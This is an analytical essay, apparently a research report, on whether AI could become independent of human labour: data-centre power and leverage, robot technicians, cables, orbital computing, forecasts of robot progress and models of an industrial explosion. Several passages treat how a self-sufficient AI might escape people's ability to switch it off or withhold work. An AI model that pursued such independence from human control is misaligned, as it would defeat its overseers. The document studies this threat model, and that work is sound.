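Forecasts are much lower. Thomas expected 2.8–3.2 GW to be operating by the end of 2026 and 5–13 GW a year later, depending on permits and delays. The 2026 forecast may have been too low. In October, Thomas (2026) wrote in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that operating capacity had nearly doubled since the June report, which would put it at almost 4 GW if he counted the same way both times. According to Haubert (2026) in *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*, the energy analytics company Enverus expects on-site plants to serve 22.5 GW of new American data-centre demand from 2026 to 2030. That is about 36% of the capacity data centres are expected to add, so the public grid would still supply most of it.

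Companies that do build these plants take control of their own power supply. A data centre on the public grid gets its electricity from a utility that also serves homes and hospitals, and the grid operator's staff can cut its supply in an emergency. When a data centre has its own plant, its owner decides when the generators run and what to switch off first, and the plant's staff work for the owner or a contractor. In Virginia, the developer Vantage has run a data centre entirely on its own gas turbines since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Thomas thinks that a 2025 Texas law, which lets the grid operator disconnect large users when power is short, may have encouraged more developers to generate their own power.

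The owner of a data centre doesn't always own the plant that powers it. In Bowling Green, Ohio, the pipeline company Williams is building a plant for Meta under a ten-year service contract. Meta avoids depending on the local utility, but it will depend on Williams and the plant's gas supplier instead. Gas is hard to store in large amounts, so most of these plants need a continuous supply by pipeline. New Mexico has already blocked a pipeline for a 2.45 GW plant that would have powered a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle. Equipment is another possible chokepoint, since five manufacturers account for 94% of the generating capacity that Thomas could trace to a maker.

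Many developers with their own gas plants plan to connect to the grid later. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) warns that they may find it profitable to keep the plants running after they connect. The report is about emissions, but keeping the plants would also affect leverage. In Emerson's terms, an owner with both a power plant and a grid connection depends less on either one, because each is an alternative to the other. A utility that threatened to cut off such a data centre would have much less leverage than it would over one with only diesel backup.

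On-site generation doesn't reduce the need for technicians and may well increase it. The big turbines that utilities prefer have waiting lists of several years, so developers are buying large numbers of smaller machines. Meta's data centre in El Paso, Texas, will have 813 gas generators of 450 kilowatts each. Assuming they all ran without a break and each needed servicing every 2,000 hours, technicians would have to service about ten a day. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* reported in October 2026 that more and more developers were calling power companies and construction firms for help with broken turbines, because they had no maintenance experts of their own. The report is plausible, but it relies on stories from the industry and doesn't count the failures.

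### Inside the data centre

Software already does most of the routine work in a large data centre. It assigns jobs to servers, monitors their temperature and moves work away from machines that fail. Since 2018, Google has let an AI system control the cooling in some of its data centres, and human operators can take over.

Meta reported in 2024 that 419 unexpected failures had interrupted a Llama 3 training run on 16,384 chips over 54 days, or about one every three hours. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, because software handled the other failures and restarted the run. But restarting a run doesn't repair broken parts. A cluster can work around them for a while, but its capacity shrinks until someone replaces them.

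Meta is now testing whether robots could do some of this repair work. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) describes several trials, drawing on WIRED's interviews with current and former Meta workers. Since June 2025, a pair of two-armed robots from Watney Robotics have been practising cable work at Meta's data centre in Altoona, Iowa. They work under human supervision and are slower than technicians. A robotic arm from Kinova turns servers off and on. In Ohio, machines from ABB remove and reinsert components, which can fix a bad connection.

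Some of the tasks are much simpler. One device just presses the power button on a small computer when someone sends it a command remotely. This saves a technician a walk, but whoever sends the command still has to work out that the computer needs restarting.

The robots also have some basic problems. Meta's inventory robots can struggle with corners and cables. Their cameras are greyscale, so they can't tell a green warning light from a red one. Workers complain about charging times and have to move some robots between buildings by hand. Better cameras and batteries would probably fix much of this. More seriously, according to Meta's internal assessment, robots can't yet do the dense cabling needed for Nvidia's GB300 systems, the kind of machines AI companies are installing. Helen Oleynikova, who runs the robotics company Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the field had produced many pilots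 and demos but "no provable working solution".

The 80% figure in press coverage of the trials comes from one Meta worker, who told WIRED that a cable-swapping robot that worked well could eventually remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles. The headline of TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* turned this into "up to 80% of human workload". The estimate has some value because the worker knows the job, but it is a guess about a robot that doesn't work well yet, and it doesn't cover electricians or cooling technicians. Meta's spokesman said the company needed more workers, "not fewer".

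Robots are further along at inspecting data centres than at repairing them. Novva, a data-centre company in Utah, uses four-legged robots from Boston Dynamics to look for overheating equipment and report it to staff. Jacobs says in *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* that people still watch the video and decide what to do. A robot like this can walk the same route every night, but a technician has to deal with whatever it finds.

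Construction robots have had clearer success at one narrow task, drilling the thousands of precisely placed holes that a data centre's concrete floor needs before workers can install the server racks. The toolmaker DeWalt and August Robotics have built a robot that drives around drilling them. According to Fast Company, it drilled more than 90,000 holes during trials, with 99.97% accuracy. A small hole takes 80 seconds and a large one 180. At those speeds, four robots working around the clock could drill 10,000 holes in about two to five days, which fits the companies' claim that the robots can do in days what takes people up to two months. But few other jobs on a building site are as regular as this one, where the floor is flat, the concrete is much the same everywhere, and the robot has a plan of every hole.

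Building a data centre takes far more people than running it. Meta expects Hyperion to need 7,500 construction workers and 1,000 permanent staff, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. An AI data centre typically employs 15 to 300 people, according to an analysis by Data Centre Geeks cited in the magazine. Forecasts for particular sites can be generous, and developers have a reason to promise jobs when they want a town to accept a data centre. In Queensland, the developers of a data centre whose main tenant will be Anthropic promise 1,400 direct jobs, about twice as many as the analysis would predict for a project of that cost.

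Wages are a weak reason to automate a workforce this small. If a one-gigawatt data centre employed 300 people at an assumed cost of $150,000 a year each, they would cost $45 million a year. The data centre would earn $10–12 billion on Thomas's estimate, so firing all of them would save less than half a percent of revenue. Avoiding downtime and being able to open new sites when technicians are scarce are much stronger reasons. Because wages are such a small share of revenue, an owner could also afford to pay technicians a great deal to stop them from walking out. The technicians might get a very good deal for themselves without changing how the AI is used.

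### Networks and cables

Telecom companies already run their networks from a few central control rooms, and they want software to take over more of the work. TM Forum, an industry association, grades their progress on a scale from 0 to 5. In simplified form, the levels are:

| Level | What the system does | What people still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Provides tools for monitoring | Operate the network by hand |
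| 1 | Carries out repetitive steps that staff have set up | Find problems and decide what to do |
| 2 | Runs some tasks by itself under fixed conditions | Analyse most problems and make the decisions |
| 3 | Notices changes and adjusts parts of the network | Share the analysis and decisions with the system |
| 4 | Predicts problems and acts across several parts of the network | Set goals and deal with exceptions |
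| 5 | Runs every service under all conditions | No routine operation |

By the mid-2020s, most large operators rated themselves at around level 2 or 3. Several were aiming for level 4 next, including China Mobile, which had set a target of 2025. Claims to have reached level 4 usually cover one task, such as switching off mobile-phone equipment at night to save power, rather than the whole network. Operators often grade themselves, so these claims deserve some suspicion. No operator has shown that it can run a whole national network at level 5.

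Even a level 5 network would need people for repairs, because the scale covers only operation. Remote control also works only while the network is working. In October 2021, a faulty command during maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet for about six hours. It also disabled the tools that engineers normally used to fix such problems, so Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where the security systems slowed them down. An AI system that managed its own network would have the same problem if it cut itself off, unless it had another connection or a robot already inside.

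Finding a break in a fibre-optic cable is the easy part. A technician sends a pulse of light down the glass and times the reflection from the break. The distance is

d = c × t / (2n)

where c is the speed of light in a vacuum, t is the time until the reflection arrives, and n, about 1.47, is how much more slowly light travels in the glass. A reflection that arrives after one millisecond comes from a break about 102 kilometres away. The crew then has to get there, dig up the cable or climb to it, cut out the damaged part and join the new fibres. A machine lines up and melts together the ends of the glass, but a person prepares them and puts them in.

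Submarine cables carry nearly all data between continents and suffer 150 to 200 faults a year, mostly from fishing gear and anchors. Repairing them also takes a ship, which drags a hook along the seabed to catch the cable. The ship often cuts the cable first, because a cable on the seabed isn't slack enough to reach the surface. The crew lifts one end, tests it and ties it to a buoy. They then find the other end, join in a new piece of cable, test the whole line and lower it back down. Robots can help find and bury cables in shallow water, but people run the ship and make the joints.

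The world has only about 60 cable ships, and some spend most of their time laying new cables. When a volcanic eruption broke Tonga's only international cable in January 2022, restoring the connection took about five weeks. A single break barely affects countries with many cables, because traffic takes another route. They would have more trouble if many cables failed at the same time and the ships couldn't keep up with the repairs.

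Existing AI systems could survive broken ocean cables better than most industries. A company usually trains a model at one site, or a few connected ones, so a broken cable doesn't stop the training, though users on other continents might lose access. The bigger problem for a self-sufficient AI would be its supply chain, since it would have to coordinate chip plants in Taiwan, machine builders in Europe and mines around the world. Satellites could carry the most important messages, but they carry much less data than cables, and people build and launch them too.

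### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to put data centres in space, where solar panels can get sunlight almost all the time and nobody has to wait for a grid connection. These projects are at an early stage. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025 and used it to run a small language model. Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites for orbital computing, but the application is weak evidence of how many it will build.

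The gap between these tests and a real data centre is enormous. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so the turbines at xAI's Colossus sites could power roughly two million of them, leaving aside cooling and other equipment. A data centre of that size in orbit would also have trouble getting rid of its heat. There is no air to carry it away, so the satellites have to radiate it into space from large panels. The power a panel radiates is

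P = εσAT⁴

where ε is how well the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴), A is the area and T is the temperature in kelvins. A panel at 300 K (27°C) with an ε of 0.9 gives off about 830 watts per square metre if both sides face empty space. One gigawatt of computing would therefore need about 1.2 square kilometres of these panels, and more if sunlight or heat from the Earth warmed them. Hotter panels could be smaller, but the chips would have to tolerate the heat or the satellites would need heat pumps.

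Technicians couldn't easily repair computing satellites in orbit. An operator would have to tolerate failed chips and eventually launch replacement satellites, as SpaceX does for its Starlink internet service, whose satellites it designs to last about five years. Orbital computing would remove the need for local technicians but require more people to build satellites and launch rockets. It would also be very hard for anyone to switch off the power in person. While the satellites lasted, whoever could send them radio commands would control them, and people on the ground who refused to work could do little except stop the next launch.

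## Could machines take over the work that people still do, and when?

Careful forecasts of when, if ever, AI will become self-sufficient differ by decades. In a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra says this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Cotra has also written that it might happen within five years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with less than a 10% chance of it happening within twenty years and a 10–20% chance of it never happening.

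Much of the gap between Cotra's and Lee's forecasts comes from what they expect of AI research, which Cotra thinks AI will automate first. In Planned Obsolescence, she guesses that within a couple of years AI systems will be able to make some progress in AI research without any people. A couple of years later they could matter more to that research than people do, and within another year human researchers would only slow it down. The resulting systems could learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need, so the main job left would be building and deploying enough robots. Lee bases his forecast on robots that companies have already tried to sell, which have nearly always spread more slowly than he expected. Cotra's ten-year forecast becomes much harder to defend if AI research doesn't speed up as she describes.

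### Brains or bodies

Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is their software, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. Who is right greatly affects how soon robots could take over physical work, because a company can copy better software to every robot it has sold but has to build better bodies one at a time.

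One way to test whether a robot is limited by its brain or its body is to have a person control it remotely. If it still can't do the job, the fault lies in its body or in the controls. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says the operator can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists, has no sense of touch and can do little more with the fingers than open and close them. Holson estimates from videos that the robots are accurate to about 1–3 centimetres. That's enough to fold a towel but far too imprecise for fitting a small part inside a fab machine. So Lee seems to be right that better brains wouldn't be enough for delicate work.

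### Touch and hands

Rodney Brooks has built humanoid robots since 1992, and one of his companies sold thousands of them. In his essay, he attacks the way companies such as Figure and Tesla train theirs, which relies largely on learning from videos of people doing things with their hands. Brooks argues that the videos leave out touch, and that people can't do much with their hands without it.

In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are anaesthetised, she fumbles, fails to pick up a fallen match and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip, and no robot hand comes close.

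Brooks also disputes that enough data will solve this, as it did for speech, images and text. In all three cases, he says, engineers already knew how to record the signal and turn it into a form that a computer could learn from. Telephone engineers, for instance, had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has done this for touch. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

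The match demonstration doesn't by itself support such a long delay, because the woman did light the match. A robot is worse off than she was, since she had feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice. But slow work can still be useful. A robot that works at 40% of a person's speed for 20 hours a day does as much as a person does in eight hours.

There may also be ways around robots' poor sense of touch. Collier, the debate's moderator, mentioned the argument that robots could make up for it with other sensors, as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes. Lee suggested giving machines bigger knobs. A spin-off of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot has also launched a hand with touch sensors over its whole surface, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). Sensors alone don't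 make a robot skilled, but thousands of these hands at work could record the touch data that Brooks says is missing.

In Figure's latest tests, robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes they had never been in (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. If the company's numbers are right, this is strong evidence that such data helps robots cope with unfamiliar places. But towel folding is one of Holson's examples of a task that needs no sense of touch, so the result doesn't refute Brooks.

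### Robots in factories

Factory trials are a better guide than home trials to how robots would do in the AI supply chain. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) covers trials in Chinese garment, electronics and car-parts factories, and Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) covers a robot in Xiaomi's car plant. 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026) and Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* have figures on speed. Nearly all the numbers come from the companies that make the robots.

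| Robot and task | Success rate | Speed | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiaomi, supplying nuts to a car production line | 98% (people: about 99%) | Kept up with the line in an earlier test | Chip.pl |
| Aitu, handling fabric for sewing | 97% at separating pieces of one fabric | 20–30% of a person's | Xinhua; 潮新闻 |
| G2, trial at an electronics factory | No errors in 2,283 tasks | One task every 12.6 seconds | Xinhua |
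| G2, tapping holes in seat-belt parts | Not given | 12.9 seconds at best (a person: about 18) | Xinhua |
| UBTech Walker S2, moving parts and stacking boxes | Not given | 30–50% of a person's | Jacobs |

Xiaomi's robot succeeded only 90.2% of the time in March 2026, so its failure rate fell from about one in ten to one in fifty within four months. At the line's fastest pace, that still means nearly eight failures in an eight-hour shift, about twice as many as a person. Chip.pl points out that Xiaomi hasn't said how often people had to step in or how often the robot needed servicing. Those figures matter more here than the success rate, because the robot needs a person when it jams but not when it fails and tries again.

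The G2 completed all 2,283 tasks in its shift without an error, which is impressive, but the shift was short. After n tasks without an error, a machine's true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 2,283 tasks that is 0.13%, or about three errors per shift.

All of these tasks are narrow, and people still do a lot to support the robots. Someone has to swap the Walker S2's hands when it changes jobs. When a reporter for 潮新闻 visited a car factory to see its humanoids, the robots had gone back to the laboratory for adjustments. Even Aitu's general manager, who sells humanoid robots, told Xinhua that they still couldn't run a whole production flow without people.

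### Enough robots, and robots that last

Companies shipped between 13,000 and 18,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The lower figure is from the research firm Omdia, as summarised in Particle News' *Omdia Names Agibot No. 1 in 2025 Humanoid Robot Shipments*. The higher figure follows from Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), which says Chinese makers shipped 14,400, about 80% of the world total. Counting is hard partly because companies disagree about what a humanoid is. The Chinese maker Unitree, for example, objects to its rival AgiBot counting robots with wheels instead of legs, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

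Humanoid robot shipments have grown very fast in 2026 by any count. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts first-half shipments at more than 22,000. IT之家's *今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports Counterpoint's total for the first nine months as over 38,000.

It's much less clear how many of these robots do useful work. Counterpoint Research says more than 60% of the first-half shipments were for entertainment, research or producing training data, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, or about 4,000 robots for the last two groups combined. The research firm Smart Analytics Global says more than 70% went to "industrial and commercial applications", according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The two firms' figures could partly agree if "commercial"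 includes robots that greet customers or perform in theme parks. A Counterpoint analyst quoted by IT之家 said that factory and warehouse robots were still at the proof-of-concept stage in the third quarter.

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even unimpressive ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The 2026 figures should therefore move him towards Cotra's view, but only a little, because so many of the robots are still used for entertainment or research.

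Lee thinks it would take 10–20 years to get from a robot with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable ones. Suppose companies ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026, as Counterpoint projects, and double that every year. They would have built a total of

50,000 × (2¹¹ − 1) ≈ 102 million

by the end of 2036, close to Cotra's date. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts slower growth, to 510,000 shipments in 2030, where yearly doubling would give 800,000. At IDC's pace, the total would reach 100 million in about 2038. Ten years of this growth would be remarkable, but the number of robots isn't the main thing that separates Cotra and Lee. They disagree more about whether the robots now leaving the factories are early versions of the ones AI would need.

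Lee's other worry is durability. A person can work for decades and heals after small injuries, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. A short life hardly slows the growth of a fleet that doubles every year. If each robot lasted only three years, seven-eighths of all the robots ever built would still be working. A short life matters more once growth stops. Keeping 100 million of these robots at work would then take 33 million new ones a year, or 100 million if they lasted only one year.

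Frequent breakdowns would be tolerable if robots could fix each other. If a robot worked 40 hours between breakdowns and each repair took another robot 10 hours, a quarter of the fleet's work would go into repairs. People do the repairs now, and this is the kind of varied, fiddly work that robots are worst at.

Brooks doubts that robots can get much cheaper. Chips became cheap because engineers kept shrinking them, but a robot that lifts boxes has to stay big and strong enough to do so. In remarks quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), he guesses that prices might eventually fall by a factor of four. His argument is a good reason not to expect robot prices to fall the way chip prices did, but it leaves out savings from mass production. Lee accepts that those savings would be fairly predictable once mass production was under way.

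### The last 1%

Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. In many factories, a simple robot bolted to the floor can do most of the work if someone puts a box of parts next to it. The company has little reason to buy a robot that could walk over and fetch the box itself, because it would cost more and break more often. Lee thinks AI would still need a large number of people because the leftover tasks are in mines, on telephone poles and in crawl spaces all over the world.

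His favourite example is Starship Technologies, whose wheeled robots deliver food along pavements. About six years before the debate, he watched them deliver lunch at a university and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. They still aren't, though the company has grown. According to Hindustan Times' *Robots could soon be delivering your pizza*, it went from 127 robots in 2018 to 2,414 in 2025, and their annual distance rose from 116,000 kilometres to 5.2 million. Starship says it has also cut human interventions per kilometre by seven-eighths. If that cut happened over the same period, total interventions still rose more than fivefold, because the robots drove about 45 times as far. Starship plans to have 12,000 robots by 2027, according to wallstreet-online's *Lieferroboter trotzen Schnee, Eis und dem Fachkräftemangel*.

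Waymo, the self-driving taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is a harder case for Lee because its cars plainly work. It operates in 15 American cities and gave 15 million rides in 2025, three times as many as the year before (Infobae, *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo*, 2026). Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, according to Hubbard's analysis of the company's reports to the state regulator (*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

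But staff still helped Waymo's cars remotely 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, about four times per 100 rides, or once every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, but the total rose because the cars drove 18% further. Lee recalls that about ten years ago Waymo's software already handled 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could tell how long the last 1% would take. Xiaomi's fast improvement with nuts likewise may not show how long the remaining errors will take to fix.

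Cotra reasonably objects to using taxis and delivery robots as a guide. They work among the public and have to satisfy city officials, while chip designers and AI companies are keen on new technology and mostly free to automate as they like. She therefore expects regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks to delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once the technology is ready. This is plausible for data centres and fabs, but less so for mines and power lines, which have their own safety rules and belong to companies that mostly serve other customers.

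She also thinks that the tasks in the last 1% will be automated together rather than one by one. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess separately, but AI learned to write essays, code and answer history questions at around the same time, when companies trained it on a very broad range of text. Cotra expects something similar for physical work. A robot with enough general skill could climb the pole and crawl under the floor without anyone having designed it for either. Figure's tests in unfamiliar homes are a small step in this direction, but its robot failed 44% of the time at household chores and is still far from being able to repair a mine.

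### Tacit knowledge and the motive to automate

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but their machines and textbooks remained. He thinks it's quite possible that the rest of humanity would take decades to get the fabs running again, because thousands of workers know things like which settings a particular machine needs. An AI that had the machines and textbooks but not the workers might have the same trouble.

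Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge while the workers are still around, because it's profitable. She adds that future AI may be much better at learning, so it could read the textbooks, do a job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her first reply is stronger, since chipmakers are already collecting the data. Trial and error takes time even for a brilliant learner. A wafer can take about three months to get through an advanced fab, so an AI that changed an early step might have to wait that long to find out whether the finished chips worked. It could test many changes at once, but it couldn't make the wafers go much faster.

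Lee isn't sure that chip companies have much to gain from replacing workers. They would save some money on salaries, but he assumes they have already automated most of the routine tasks, and he doubts that the fabs would run much faster without people. Cotra and Collier answer that the larger gain would come from building more fabs. TSMC can't keep up with demand for AI chips, and American fabs struggle to find trained staff. Lee agrees that building more fabs would be very profitable, but he suspects that the shortage is of Taiwanese engineers' expertise, which robots wouldn't provide.

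If he's right, companies have a stronger motive to automate the engineers' expertise than the technicians' manual work. The motive is even weaker further up the supply chain. A company that makes valves for many industries gains little from automating its factory for the sake of AI. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would be worth using there anyway, and that AI companies could take over suppliers that moved too slowly.

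### People who follow instructions

AI that had engineers' knowledge but no good robots could direct people to do the physical work. It would compare what a technician's camera showed with the manual and records of earlier faults, then give instructions through an earpiece. The technician would do the manual work, with hands that each have about 17,000 pressure sensors. Lee thinks AI-directed human labour like this could in theory run a whole society a decade or more before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost.

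AI that instructs workers through an earpiece would reduce the need for experts well before it reduced the need for workers. A company might hire more people, because beginners work more slowly. Some skills, such as welding, also can't be learned from spoken instructions alone. 潮新闻 describes experienced chemical plant workers who can tell what a machine is doing from its noise and vibration. A microphone could pick up the same sound, but an AI could interpret it only if it had learned what it meant from someone or from past breakdowns.

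This arrangement could also speed up the arrival of robots. Brooks describes how Tesla already has workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts and pick things up, so that its robots can learn from the recordings. An AI that guided thousands of technicians through repairs would collect similar recordings of much more valuable work, though the recordings wouldn't capture touch unless the technicians also wore gloves with sensors.

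### How many people AI needs

Cotra guesses, without a count, that AI now needs tens of millions of people. Lee, who hasn't counted either, also says "tens of millions", but he is talking about a society that AI runs and where humans do the physical work. Later in the conversation he says it could be millions or hundreds of millions.

Estimates of how many workers AI's supply chains need depend on whom they count. Suppose a copper mine has 1,000 workers and 1% of its copper ends up in data centres and power plants for AI. One method assigns AI 1% of the workers, which is ten people. Another counts the workers the mine would need if AI were its only customer, which might still be several hundred, because ten people couldn't run the mine. The second method gives a much larger total and is closer to what self-sufficiency requires.

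Labour statistics don't help much in counting the people AI depends on, because governments sort workers by industry. Those workers also need food and medical care, so a full count would have to include some farmers and doctors. Some of the people who help aren't on any payroll. In Finland, passers-by lift Starship's robots out of snowdrifts, and a director at the company's supermarket partner has had to ask them to stop in case they hurt themselves, according to Hindustan Times.

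The answer also depends on how long the AI has to operate without human workers. It could run for an afternoon without miners or chip technicians, but not for ten years. A useful survey would record how many people each step in the supply chain needs and how long that step could continue without them. The companies that know this have little reason to publish it, and many of them don't know how their own suppliers would cope.

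### Microscopic machines

Cotra mentions the possibility that very capable AI could skip most of today's industry by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves. She imagines that AI might eventually run inside machines like bacteria, which could reproduce within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. She finds it hard to rule this out even within ten years. Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably find some way to do without people, but that an approach this different could take decades to develop.

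Bacteria show that microscopic machines can copy themselves quickly from simple materials, but not that anyone could design one from scratch, let alone one that runs an AI model. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes, but they didn't know what 149 of them did. They also had to put its artificial DNA into an existing cell.

An AI that tried this would at first need people or robots to do the laboratory experiments. But it might need only a few well-equipped laboratories, so it could become self-sufficient while millions of people still worked in mines, fabs and power stations.

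## How fast could a fully automated industry grow?

A company that doubles its machines needs more people to run them. Because the workforce grows slowly, extra factories would soon stand idle, so there is little point in building them. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) writes that this is why the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and uses most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that robots able to do all human work would remove this limit, because factories could make robots that build more factories. The result would be an industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth of physical production.

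Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when machines could do all this work. Estimates of how fast industry could grow begin at the point when machines can do it.

### The maximum growth rate

Suppose, as an illustration, that an economy makes only one product, a machine that can make more of itself. Each $1 of yearly output uses up $0.50 in inputs and wear, and producing it takes $0.70 worth of machines. That leaves a surplus of $0.50. If all of it goes into new machines, the economy grows at a rate of

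g = 0.50 / 0.70 ≈ 71% a year.

New machines help build others as soon as they are ready, so growth compounds continuously, and the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.71, or about a year. If people consume half the surplus, $0.25 is left to invest, so growth falls to 36% a year and the doubling time rises to 1.9 years.

A real economy makes thousands of products, and each industry depends on many others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s to track these dependencies. His tables list what every industry buys from every other, so the column for aluminium shows how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. In 1945, he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

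The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. If people consume nothing, everything the industries make has to go to one of three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is the list of each industry's yearly output. A gives the inputs that each dollar of output uses up, D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K gives the machines and buildings needed to produce that dollar each year. With one industry, the equation reduces to g = (1 − A − D) / K, which is the calculation above. With many industries, solving it means finding the mix of outputs at which they all grow at the same rate, because any industry that fell behind would soon slow the others.

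### Binder's estimates

Binder applied this method to the 2017 American tables, the most recent detailed set, which cover 402 industries. He finds that a fully automated economy using that year's production methods could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for the time it takes to build things. He measures physical output because prices, and therefore GDP, would mean very little once machines made nearly everything.

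Robots add surprisingly little to the cost. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock, doing work worth $30 an hour, pays for itself in about six weeks. Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, shows what happens to the doubling time as he adds this and other costs:

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time at current operating hours | Doubling time with plants running day and night |
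| --- | --- | --- |
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Adding the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Adding costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Adding construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Adding consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

At the fastest growth rate, construction would make up about a fifth of output, compared with 5% today, and machinery 17%, compared with 1%. Robot factories and data centres together would account for only 2%. In Binder's technical series, making robots and computing ten times as expensive raises the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years if plants run day and night. Growth would still be extremely fast, but that is a big slowdown, and it doesn't really support the conclusion in his article that such a cost increase wouldn't slow growth significantly. Brooks's doubts about cheap robots therefore matter more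 than the article suggests.

Binder gets similar results for other rich countries. With free labour, the doubling time ranges from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany, excluding Ireland and Britain, whose figures look unreliable.

Construction delays matter more the faster an economy grows, because a half-finished factory produces nothing while everything around it multiplies. If new machines in the one-product economy start work only after a delay of L years, the growth rate has to satisfy

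g = 0.71 × e^(−gL).

A six-month delay cuts growth from 71% to about 54% a year, and a two-year delay cuts it to about 35%. Binder assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The delay for a building is about half its construction time, since builders install some of the materials near the end. Even so, the delay for chip fabs is much longer than six months, and an AI population can't expand for long without them.

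Growth would also start slowly, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity output would double in about four years and again in another two. Electricity output would grow slowly because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the first doubling at 2.4 to 4.3 years, depending on how many hours a day the machines run. These figures leave out construction delays, which would raise the lower figure to about four years. In the same model, the number of robots grows from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

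The automated sector wouldn't need much money to get started. If investors put 13% of American output into it every year, total output would double in about five years. If they put in 0.1%, it would take about twelve. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only about seven years because the sector soon produces most of its own growth. If this is right, a fairly small group of investors could start an industrial explosion, provided they could buy the machines and materials they needed from everyone else.

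### Three stages

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages. AI-directed human labour comes first because it needs better AI but not better robots. The second stage is fully autonomous robot factories, where machines replace the workers and build more machines. The third is nanotechnology, with microscopic machines that copy themselves within days or weeks. That estimate is based on living things such as fruit flies, which can double in number within days. Fruit flies show that something with a brain can reproduce that fast, but they don't show that machines could build things like power stations at that speed.

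Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. They expect a gain of about 2× from bringing ordinary workers closer to the level of the best, 3× from running firms better and 2× from office workers moving into manual jobs. A forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that this could happen "within a few years".

A tenfold gain seems too high, at least that quickly. Binder cites American data in which a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50% more output from its inputs than the average plant. He assumes AI could close only about a third of the gap between strong and weak plants. Forethought's 3× figure may be based on a different measure of productivity. The more basic problem is that ten times as much output also takes far more steel, machinery and electricity, however good the workers are. In Binder's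 model, electricity output takes 5 to 8 years to grow eightfold, even with no shortage of labour.

For the robot factories, Forethought tentatively estimates that the number of robots could double in about a year, based on two methods. In the first, American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half that of its machines and buildings, so it could reproduce them in about two years, and better management by AI might cut that to one. The second starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Building new factories in a hurry would be expensive, which raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI labour in robot production lowers it to about one.

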